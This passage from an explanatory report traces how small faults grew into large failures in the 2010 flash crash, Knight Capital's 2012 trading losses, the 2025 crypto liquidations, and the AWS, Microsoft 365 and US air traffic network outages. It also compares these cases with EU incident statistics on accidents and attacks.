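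Brakes on single exchanges also left orders free to trade elsewhere. According to Donohue, the New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders probably moved to exchanges without a matching control, and less than two minutes later the shares traded at one cent. Donohue had an interest in praising the futures exchange's pause, but the joint report also describes the futures price recovering while some shares kept falling. The market-wide halt was not triggered because the Dow Jones index fell just under 10 per cent, and the limit at that hour was 20 per cent.

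### The dispute over the seller

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, defended the mutual fund's orders as legitimate and consistent with normal practice. It pointed out that the program accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising.

The program's small share of trading may result from its design. Because it tracked the previous minute's volume, its share of current trading fell whenever volume was growing. If volume doubles in a minute, a 9 per cent target produces a 4.5 per cent share. Total volume is also a misleading measure when traders are reselling the same contracts to one another. According to the CFTC and SEC, between 2:32 and 2:45 sellers who were not just trading in and out sold about 80,000 contracts net, while the corresponding buyers bought only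 about 50,000. The program sold about 35,000, more than the difference of about 30,000. Some of those buyers may have come only because the price was falling, so the crash might still have happened without the program.

CME Group's stronger point is that the same program sold faster during the recovery, once buyers had returned, but with much less effect. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the crash without the shortage of standing orders.

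*The Flash Crash*, by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, uses trade records that identify each account to compare high-frequency trading on 6 May with the three previous days. High-frequency traders at first bought from the long-term sellers, then competed with them to sell, which appears to have made the fall worse. Their pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. It was harmless on other days but did damage when few buyers were willing to hold what they bought, and no high-frequency trader's program had to malfunction.

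### Navinder Sarao and the question of intent

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the market on 6 May 2010 and many other days. His method was spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give other traders a false idea of supply and demand.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes a program that placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the market moved, so other traders could see the orders but would rarely fill them. Many firms' programs read the list of waiting orders and sell when sellers seem to outnumber buyers.

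Sarao ran this program from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. on 6 May. Its orders eventually totalled 3,600 contracts and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders on display. He cancelled them a minute before the steepest fall began, when they were almost as large as all the waiting buy orders combined. He also placed smaller false orders by hand until 2:45.

Sarao admitted the allegations in a settlement. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book and imposed more than $38 million in sanctions. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records that he also pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted illicit gains of at least $12.8 million over several years. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed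 for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government pursue other cases.

No trial tested whether he caused the crash. In its charges, the CFTC (2015) alleged only that he had contributed to the conditions that led to it. *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a legal commentary from FindKnowDo, dismissed as unsupported the claim that he caused the crash.

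The case makes the flash crash much weaker evidence that large failures can happen without hostile intent. The official account in 2010 named no manipulator, but James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's report as its acting chief economist, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that investigators had the entire order book and did not check it for spoofing. Donohue had also told regulators that the exchange's review had so far found no evidence of improper activity. An accident report that doesn't mention malice is therefore weak evidence that there was none, unless the investigators looked for it.

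The case also doesn't establish that intent was necessary for the crash. According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao used the program on at least 442 trading days. On 4 May he ran it for more than three hours and there was no flash crash. The mutual fund's earlier sale of similar size had not caused one either. Neither was enough alone, and nobody can rerun the afternoon of the crash with only one of them. Sarao wanted brief price swings that he could trade on, and he was not charged with trying to crash the market. Any contribution his orders made came through other traders' reactions, which also spread the effects of the mutual fund's honest sale.

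### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in listed US shares, is a clearer example of an unintended failure. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, began to trade without limit.

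1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test Power Peg again. This left a latent defect.
2. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
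3. From 27 July technicians installed the new code in stages. One of them missed the last of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August an internal system began sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
5. After the market opened, orders with the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were complete.
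6. Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

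Undoing the most recent change is usually a sensible response to a fault, but it failed at Knight because the new code had kept the old code from running. Disconnecting the router would have been safer, since a broker that sends no orders loses business but does no further damage. Knight's staff could have done this, but they had no guidance on when to do it.

The SEC found that Knight lacked several checks:

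- **Installation.** A second technician did not have to review new code on the router's servers.
- **Old code.** No written rule required staff to retest unused code after changing it.
- **Warnings.** The error emails were not part of Knight's monitoring.
- **Output.** Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- **Capital.** No firm-wide limit automatically blocked further orders.
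- **Response.** No procedure told staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had some limits that might have helped, but they either did not cover the right orders or could not stop them. A price cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have been triggered almost at once.

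Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw the account growing at the opening, but it mixed trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

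### The market access rule

The SEC charged Knight under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It mainly requires them to have controls designed to stop an order before it reaches the exchange if the order exceeds preset credit or capital limits, is a duplicate, or has an unreasonable price or size. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

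Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule had required Knight to have brakes for about a year before the failure, but this did little good because Knight's reviewers checked only the controls that already existed. They listed these controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if the router itself went wrong. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC considered inadequate.

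### Why the two failures needed different brakes

The flash crash was a feedback loop among many firms. A short pause could interrupt it because much of the selling was a response to other traders, and the sellers could reconsider. Knight's router would have kept trading regardless of what others did. A five-second market-wide pause would only have delayed its orders, so the router needed a limit on its own output.

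Such a limit would probably not have prevented the flash crash. CME Group reported that its credit controls and order-size limits worked as designed on 6 May. The mutual fund sent its orders in small quantities that it could afford, so no single order was an error a filter could have caught. Both cases needed fast automatic brakes, but the brakes had to act at different points.

Another difference is that most of the loss stayed with Knight, even though it was trading on tightly coupled markets. Other investors did get better or worse prices as a result. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10 per cent. But the SEC's order describes no chain of other firms' systems failing in response. The speed of trading within one firm was enough to make a small mistake very expensive.

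### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, forced sales meant to protect cryptocurrency exchanges made up much of the selling in a crash. Many traders on these exchanges use perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader can put up $1,000 to hold a position worth $10,000, and a 10 per cent fall in the price then wipes out the stake. Exchanges therefore liquidate losing positions, meaning they close them by force before the losses exceed the stake. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges depend on this to stay solvent. But a forced sale can push the price down and trigger the next trader's liquidation.

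*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) attributes the crash to a surprise US announcement of tariffs on Chinese goods. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, and buyers disappeared from the markets for many coins.

When liquidation cannot cover the losses, an exchange may use a second brake called auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable positions on the other side. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) examines its use on the exchange Hyperliquid, which closed about $2.05 billion of positions that day, mostly within five minutes. This protects the exchange, but a trader who held one of those positions to insure against losses elsewhere loses that protection.

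The feedback loop may have been weaker than the size of the crash suggests. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) used a log of individual trades and describes the branching as subcritical (λ below 1). Such a cascade can still multiply the effect of a large shock. The paper also classes the crash as external in origin, because prices had not been slow to recover from small disturbances, a sign that can precede a collapse. It warns that this label does not identify the cause, since that sign did appear before a crash that followed similar tariff news in April 2025.

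The data are less complete than those for the American cases. Binance, another large exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) had to infer intraday liquidations from other trading figures. The evidence that forced sales added to a fall that had already started is stronger than the evidence for any exact measure of the loop. The initial shock was also a US government tariff announcement rather than a small error, so the case is better evidence of how coupling and brakes affect a shock than of how large failures begin.

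Mistakes are also harder to reverse on exchanges where customers hold their own crypto assets. The American exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades on the evening of the flash crash. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that a crypto exchange often cannot recover money from such customers later, so its rules must settle the losses immediately.

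## Investigations of cloud and network outages

Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and software from large data centres. Many organisations depend on the same few providers, so a fault inside one can stop thousands of otherwise unrelated services. Companies and officials have described three recent outages in enough detail to trace each one from the first error to the repair. Two hit cloud companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft. The third hit the network that carries radio and radar signals for US air traffic control, a few hours after Microsoft's outage ended and during a wider run of outages that month.

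| Outage | First error | What spread it | Missing or failed brake | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | Two copies of an updating program erased a database's network address | Services that needed the database, then backlogs and health checks | No adequate limit on recovery work or on the capacity that health checks could remove | Engineers restored the address, throttled work and switched off automatic failover |
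| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026 | A defective software change in July | Automatic rerouting from failed servers to working ones | Partitions in the gateway did not hold | Engineers reversed the change and restarted servers in groups |
| US air traffic network, 13 November 2026 | A router installation on a faulty line, by the government's account | A flood of connection attempts | No effective limit on those attempts | Technicians blocked two sites and disabled a router function |

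### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

AWS divides its cloud into geographic regions, and this outage began in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of the machines behind it. Those machines change constantly, so AWS uses software to update the DNS records.

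One program, the planner, regularly draws up a new list of machines for each name. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, run independently in separate groups of data centres, and each tries to install the latest plan. AWS runs three so that updates continue if one fails. On the night of 19 October two of them interfered with each other:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one installed, and started work. It then met unusually long delays.
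2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a faster enactor installed one of them everywhere.
3. The slow enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional name and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check was now out of date.
4. The fast enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just installed. It deleted the old plan that was now in use, which left DynamoDB's name with no addresses.
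5. Deleting the active plan also left the system in a state where no enactor could install another, so people had to repair it.

Both enactors worked as designed, as did the legs and software of the Mars Polar Lander. If the enactors had checked each plan's age in the same step as writing it, they would have rejected the old one. The accident also could not have happened with only one enactor, since it would have had no other to fall behind. This supports Perrow's objection that backups add new ways to fail, although a single enactor would have stopped all updates whenever it broke down.

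The domain name lost its addresses at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS fault 50 minutes later and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40. The database fault lasted less than three hours, but the whole event lasted fourteen and a half.

**The server manager.** Much of the remaining time went on EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A program that manages the physical servers holds a lease on each one and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out during the database fault. AWS needed a lease only to change something, and this slack let virtual machines that were already running carry on normally. But AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

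When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts expired before it could complete them. It queued more attempts and stopped making progress. This was a metastable failure, sustained by the system's own recovery work. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28.

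That recovery overloaded the next system in line, which sends network settings to virtual machines. That system had hours of delayed changes to work through, so new machines started but could not communicate properly. The delays did not return to normal until 10:36.

AWS's load balancers spread requests across a customer's machines. A separate health-check system regularly tests the load balancers and those machines and removes any that fail. This system began using new virtual machines before their network settings had arrived, so some tests failed even though the equipment was healthy. The results switched between failing and passing, so the system kept removing working capacity and putting it back.

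The switching also gave the health-check system more work and slowed it down. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity out of service across whole groups of data centres. Customers saw connection errors when too little capacity remained. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

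AWS also shed some load deliberately. Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs, had lost machines because of the failed health checks. Engineers throttled Lambda's background jobs so that requests needing an immediate answer could use the remaining capacity.

The failure mostly stayed within the Northern Virginia region, with two notable exceptions. For about an hour and a half, customers of the Redshift data-analysis service in every region could not run queries with one type of login, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but legitimate users were then blocked because a system that holds account details returned invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but this safeguard did not detect invalid responses.

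Redshift had another problem with automatic repair. When some of its machines could not renew their credentials, software tried to replace them, but the replacements could not start. The affected databases were unavailable in the meantime, and AWS did not restore the last of them until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after DynamoDB recovered.

AWS promised several limits and tests:

- A limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover.
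- A better throttle on work entering EC2's data-propagation systems, based on the length of the waiting queue.
- More tests of how the server manager recovers, in addition to existing tests at large scale.
- Extra protection against incorrect DNS plans.

AWS also disabled the DNS planner and enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race between them. It gave no dates for the other changes.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

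The Microsoft outage cut off email for most Exchange Online users for almost 24 hours. Connections to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services pass through gateway servers. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the company's final account, attributes the outage to a defect in these servers that appeared only when reduced capacity, extra traffic from the Teams chat service and peak North American demand coincided.

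The defect came from a fix that Microsoft made specifically for the gateway. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible for the platform, explains that the defect caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for a lock that only one can hold at a time. Under heavy load, this exhausted a server's processor and memory until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly tested on weaker machines with fewer cores, and with different traffic.

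Microsoft's final report gives a fuller sequence than its first statements did, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* describes. Times are in UTC, five hours ahead of New York:

1. At 01:07 on 12 November a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out. Teams automatically failed over to the gateway that Exchange Online used.
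2. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. Microsoft said the rest would normally have been enough.
3. At 16:20, as North American demand neared its peak, gateway servers began to stop responding.
4. Traffic management software moved their connections to working servers. The extra load triggered the same defect there.
5. In less than two hours most of the North American servers had failed. Traffic then moved to other regions and spread the disruption worldwide.

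If work is spread evenly, losing 14 per cent of a pool's servers raises the load on each remaining server by about 16 per cent, and losing 80 per cent raises it to five times the usual load. Microsoft's calculation that it had enough spare capacity was probably right for servers without the defect. Servers with the defect failed at a lower load than Microsoft expected, so the gateway had less spare capacity than its operators could see.

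Early accounts differed on how much of the gateway failed. Lamanna's statement of 16 November gave a figure of more than 80 per cent without naming a region, and some reports took it to mean the whole gateway. The final report applies the figure to North American servers only, as El Cronista (2026) also records. The regional figure is better because it is later and more specific. It also fits the order of events in the global outage, since traffic spilled into other regions after North American capacity ran out.

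Partitions inside the gateway should have kept the failure from spreading between regions, but Lamanna said a separate problem had stopped them from working, according to Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft's preliminary report did not explain that problem. Teams and the file-sharing services could move to the company's other gateway and recovered earlier, but Exchange Online was too large to move.

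Microsoft took three hours, until 19:20, to establish that the problem was the number of unavailable servers and not a surge in traffic. An internal memo quoted by IBTimes UK called the response a "fog of war", with more than 11,000 messages across 11 group chats. Microsoft's engineers had diagnostic data, but it was scattered across several systems, whereas engineers at Three Mile Island and FirstEnergy had lacked an essential instrument or alarm.

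Repairs were slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was several months old, and its automatic recovery was not built for a failure this widespread, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code, then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. They began at 07:20 on 13 November and worked in groups, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. The disruption ended at 16:10.

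Email has slack because a sending server can keep a message and try again later. Microsoft doubled the time Exchange Online would keep trying, from 24 to 48 hours, and said no business messages were permanently lost. People who needed their email that day had no such slack. Kehoe reports in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* that some British hospitals rescheduled procedures and New Zealand's immigration service paused visa processing.

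Microsoft's final report treats the three operating conditions as normal and the defect as the cause. But the defect had been harmless for more than three months, so it was not enough to cause the outage by itself either. Fixing it prevents a repeat of this outage, but another defect that appears under heavy load could start the same cascade if rerouting stays unlimited.

Microsoft's plans address both tight coupling and missing brakes. They include smaller failure zones, a partitioned gateway and a different response when Teams has to fail over, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). Microsoft also plans to add load shedding, according to internal memos described in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Declares Internal 'Code Red' to Resolve Future Outages*. Some of the work runs into 2027 and some has no date, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft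 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

### Releasing a change to everyone at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file made Falcon look for a 21st value where the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory outside the permitted range and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. This was a common-mode failure in Perrow's terms, because the computers crashed after CrowdStrike released the same file to all of its customers at once, not because the failure spread from one computer to another. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of those computers and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed.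 It later began releasing such files in stages.

A staged release catches only defects that appear during the stages. Microsoft introduced its July change over several weeks and saw no problems, because the combination of heavy load and extra Teams traffic had not yet occurred. More stages would probably not have helped unless one had reproduced that load on the newer servers.

Companies also have reasons to release changes faster. Jason Henderson, who runs the core of Microsoft 365, wants urgent security fixes to be safely in use worldwide within an hour of a problem's detection, after one urgent fix took five or six days. A delay of days leaves a known flaw open to attackers, but an hour is little time to notice a slow or rare fault in the first group of servers to receive the fix.

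### The US air traffic network, November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depends on a telecommunications network that the contractor L3Harris runs. L3Harris has been replacing the network's old copper lines with optical fibre and installing new routers, which direct data between parts of the network. FAA head Bryan Bedford described the preliminary findings to a House subcommittee on 1 December 2026, and FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes his testimony.

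A technician tried to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October but could not get it to work. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself. Bedford said that the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, which spread through the network. Another router, which L3Harris had installed about three weeks earlier at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also malfunctioned.

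Older routers received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk. Many modern servers could easily handle that rate, but it made these routers unstable. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude flights, and that the trouble sometimes affected backup lines as well as primary ones. Whatever limits the network had did not protect the older routers. Bedford accepted that the failure had exposed a vulnerability in the system as well as a bad installation.

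It took hours to find the source. Cisco, which makes the older routers, concluded in a report that L3Harris had prolonged the disruption by detecting the instability late, according to *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times. L3Harris eventually stabilised the network by blocking traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo. Technicians also disabled a broadcasting function on those routers and about 60 similar ones.

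At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the FAA ordered aircraft across the country to stay on the ground. The order kept more aircraft from entering airspace where controllers could not rely on their radio and radar, but it did not affect the flood of data. Controllers safely landed the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air using the equipment that still worked, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The FAA let essential military, police and emergency flights continue, and lifted the order at 8:15 p.m.

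Aircraft at the gate are already safe, so by halting departures the FAA gave the whole system a safe state, which aircraft in flight don't have. People had time to apply this brake because air traffic builds up over minutes and hours. The connection attempts, by contrast, arrived at a rate of hundreds per second, so software would have had to stop them.

The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights that day, though the ground stop, which served as the brake, did not cause all of them. Airlines spent the weekend moving aircraft and crews back into position, and Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) cites a Reuters count of more than 18,000 cancellations over three days. Nobody knows how many accidents the order prevented, if any. But controllers had intermittent signals at most of their centres, and letting thousands more aircraft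 take off would have used up the capacity they needed to land the ones already flying.

**The dispute.** The companies and officials involved disagree about who was responsible:

- **L3Harris** blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre.
- **Cisco** found that L3Harris had installed new routers at the edge of the network with a broadcasting feature better suited to its centre.
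- **Hewlett Packard Enterprise**, which makes the new Juniper routers, says its product worked as L3Harris had configured it.
- **Sean Duffy**, the transportation secretary, says the two types can work together and blames L3Harris for its errors and poor monitoring.

These accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because two routers can be compatible in one configuration and incompatible in another. The dispute is about who should have found the bad combination before it was installed. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the FAA also takes part in testing new equipment and that Bedford promised closer supervision of the contractor.

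L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. That record may be weak evidence about the new routers. The company had told lawmakers that only 69 of the 400 it had installed were operating, out of more than 3,600 that it expects to convert. An earlier router upgrade, by L3Harris's predecessor in November 2009, delayed and cancelled hundreds of flights, and the FAA found that a system for alerting engineers to overloaded routers had failed.

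At a Senate hearing on 2 December, Duffy accused L3Harris of refusing to hand over its network logs. The company replied that FAA officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since 14 November. Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's oversight of it. The FAA has suspended further installations of these routers in the meantime.

Both sides have money at stake. L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million in the 2026 financial year, while Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, partly to replace the L3Harris network sooner. The inspector general's findings should be more useful than either side's account, if the logs are complete.

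### How failover and health checks spread a failure

Failover normally hides small faults. Lamanna said that Microsoft's software often reroutes traffic and that this usually makes the service resilient. Rerouting helps when the cause of a failure is confined to one server and the others have room for its work, but in a large outage neither condition may hold.

An operator should be suspicious when many health checks fail together. If each of ten servers has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down in a given minute, independently of the others, the chance that exactly five break down in that minute is about one in four trillion. The cause is almost certainly something the servers share, possibly the health check itself or the network it uses. AWS's checks failed because network settings arrived late, so removing the equipment could not solve the problem.

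The limit that AWS promised addresses this problem. Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 80 to carry its load, and health checks fail on 50. Without a limit, software removes all 50 and overloads the rest. With a limit of 20, it keeps 80 in service. If the checks were wrong, customers notice nothing. If all 50 servers really are broken, 30 of them stay in use and three-eighths of requests fail. Removing all 50 would do no better, because the remaining servers could handle only five-eighths of the requests. The limit does more harm when there is plenty of spare capacity, because it then keeps broken servers in use when the service could run without them.

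Microsoft's servers really had stopped responding, so better health checks would not have prevented that cascade. Moving their connections also moved the heavy load that triggered the defect. Load shedding would have been safer, but the engineers would have had to set a load limit without knowing about the defect, perhaps by watching for servers slowing down.

Failover can also join parts that designers had kept separate, so a backup route needs its own limit on what it accepts. Microsoft ran two gateways with different designs so that a fault in one would not affect the other. Once Teams had moved to Exchange Online's gateway, a routing problem that had affected only Teams helped bring down email 15 hours later. The air traffic network's backup line had a similar effect because it carried the flood that a fault on the primary line had started.

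Switching off failover is a reasonable emergency measure but a poor permanent one. AWS ran its load balancers without it for four and a half hours. If a group of data centres had really failed during that time, it would have stayed in use until somebody removed it by hand.

### Reports that companies write about themselves

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that had the outages. The blackout investigators were outside experts, and the SEC could compel Knight Capital to produce its records, but AWS and Microsoft chose what to publish. Both companies know their own systems best, but they also have customers to reassure, which gives them reason both to explain a failure and to make it look unusual and solved.

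AWS describes its technical mistakes in enough detail for an engineer to check whether the steps in its account would produce the outage. But it does not explain why one enactor was so slow that night, or estimate how many customers lost service. Microsoft's account changed between versions. Lamanna first attributed the missing 14 per cent of gateway capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, while the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The difference matters because a company can postpone planned maintenance when traffic has just moved onto the same servers.

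Outsiders can check the timing and scale of an outage more easily than its cause. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about online services, received more than 7.7 million reports about the Microsoft outage in 60 hours. US reports peaked at 18:25 UTC, about two hours after Microsoft says the failure began. That fits the company's statement that most of the North American servers failed within two hours. Kehoe, who works for the site's owner, also found that the wider internet was not slower than usual, so the fault was probably inside Microsoft's platform, as the company said.

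Microsoft and the FAA both reported no sign of a cyberattack. As with the flash crash, this is weak evidence that there was no attack unless investigators looked for one, and neither organisation has published how it did so. AWS's account is stronger because it describes every step from an ordinary delay to an empty DNS record, and none of them requires an attacker. The FAA also describes a plausible sequence of events, but the parties who hold the logs still disagree about part of it.

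## Counts of causes across many incidents

Investigators studied the failures described so far because they were large. These cases therefore cannot show how often small errors spread or what share of outages come from attacks. European regulators now collect enough reports for a reasonable estimate of the share that come from attacks. Counts of how failures spread cover fewer incidents and are less systematic.

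### Accidents and attacks in official records

Telecoms companies in the EU must report significant incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, counted 188 incidents in 2024, the most since the series began in 2012. They measured the damage in user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the incident's length in hours.

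| Root cause | Incidents, 2024 | Share of incidents, 2024 | Share of user hours lost, 2024 | Share of user hours lost, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 31% | 88% |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 23% | 5% |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 35% | 2% |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 11% | 5% |

Malicious actions made up only 6 per cent of the 1,930 incidents that ENISA recorded from 2012 to 2024. Few of these actions involved skilled hacking. Nearly half were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, and 2 per cent exploited a software vulnerability. In 2024, arson, cable cutting and cable theft accounted for all the user hours lost to malicious actions.

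The shares by lost user hours change much more from year to year, because a few very large incidents dominate the totals. Faulty software changes accounted for 2,731 million lost user hours in 2023, 70 per cent of that year's total, but only 524 million in 2024. The average malicious incident led to about 2.5 times as many lost user hours as the average system failure in 2024, but less than half as many in 2023. One year's figures are therefore not a reliable measure of how much damage attacks do compared with accidents.

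These figures are stronger evidence that large failures can happen without hostile intent than that they start from small errors. Faulty software changes, the closest match to the small errors at Knight Capital and Microsoft, accounted for 30 per cent of the user hours lost in 2024. Floods, storms and other natural events, which are not small errors, accounted for more.

A second official series covers finance, where EU firms have had to report major computer incidents under common rules since January 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) analyses 3,383 of these incidents. Firms attributed 50 per cent to system failures, 32 per cent to external events, 19 per cent to process failures and 12 per cent to human error. Firms could choose more than one cause, so these shares overlap. They classed 10 per cent of the incidents as cybersecurity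 incidents, and 31 per cent of the attacks involved stealing or altering data, which does not necessarily interrupt a service.

The finance series records affected clients and transactions, not user hours. Nearly 60 per cent of incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, while 30 incidents, about 1 per cent, affected more than a million transactions. Each affected firm files its own report, so a fault in a shared dependency can appear dozens of times. On 27 February 2025 a rare storage fault stopped the Eurosystem's main payment system for about ten hours, and reports rose sharply that month. They rose again in April, when the Iberian blackout cut off bank branches and card terminals. If accidents hit shared suppliers more often than attacks do, the 10 per cent figure understates the share of separate events caused by attacks.

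Neither series records whether tight coupling spread the fault or whether a brake failed. The closest available figure is the share of incidents that began at another company, which was about a third of telecoms incidents in 2024 and 29 per cent of those in finance. This shows that firms depend heavily on one another, but not how many incidents a boundary or limit would have contained.

Both series also leave out incidents below the reporting thresholds. Naydenov and colleagues warn that most countries have lowered their telecoms thresholds in recent years, so part of the rise since 2012 may come from fuller reporting. Small faults that a brake stopped rarely appear, and the 2024 telecoms data include just one near miss and two incidents that affected only backup equipment. We therefore can't use these series to calculate what fraction of small errors grow into large ones.

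In ENISA's wider data, which cover many sectors, malfunctions had long outnumbered malicious actions, but in 2025 malicious actions suddenly overtook them. Otmar Lendl, who compiles similar statistics for Austria, suspects in CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026) that new EU reporting rules are partly responsible. In the Austrian data, voluntary reports include a much higher share of attacks than compulsory ones. Suppose 10 of 100 compulsory reports describe attacks, and new rules bring in 100 voluntary reports, of which 90 describe attacks. The share of attacks in the data then rises from 10 to 50 per cent, even if the actual number of attacks hasn't changed. Lendl could not test this explanation because ENISA doesn't publish the necessary breakdown, so attacks may really have increased as well.

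### How software failures start and continue

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures, which continue after their trigger has ended. They list 21 but give the total as 22 in their abstract, probably because they include a case at Twitter that they describe separately.

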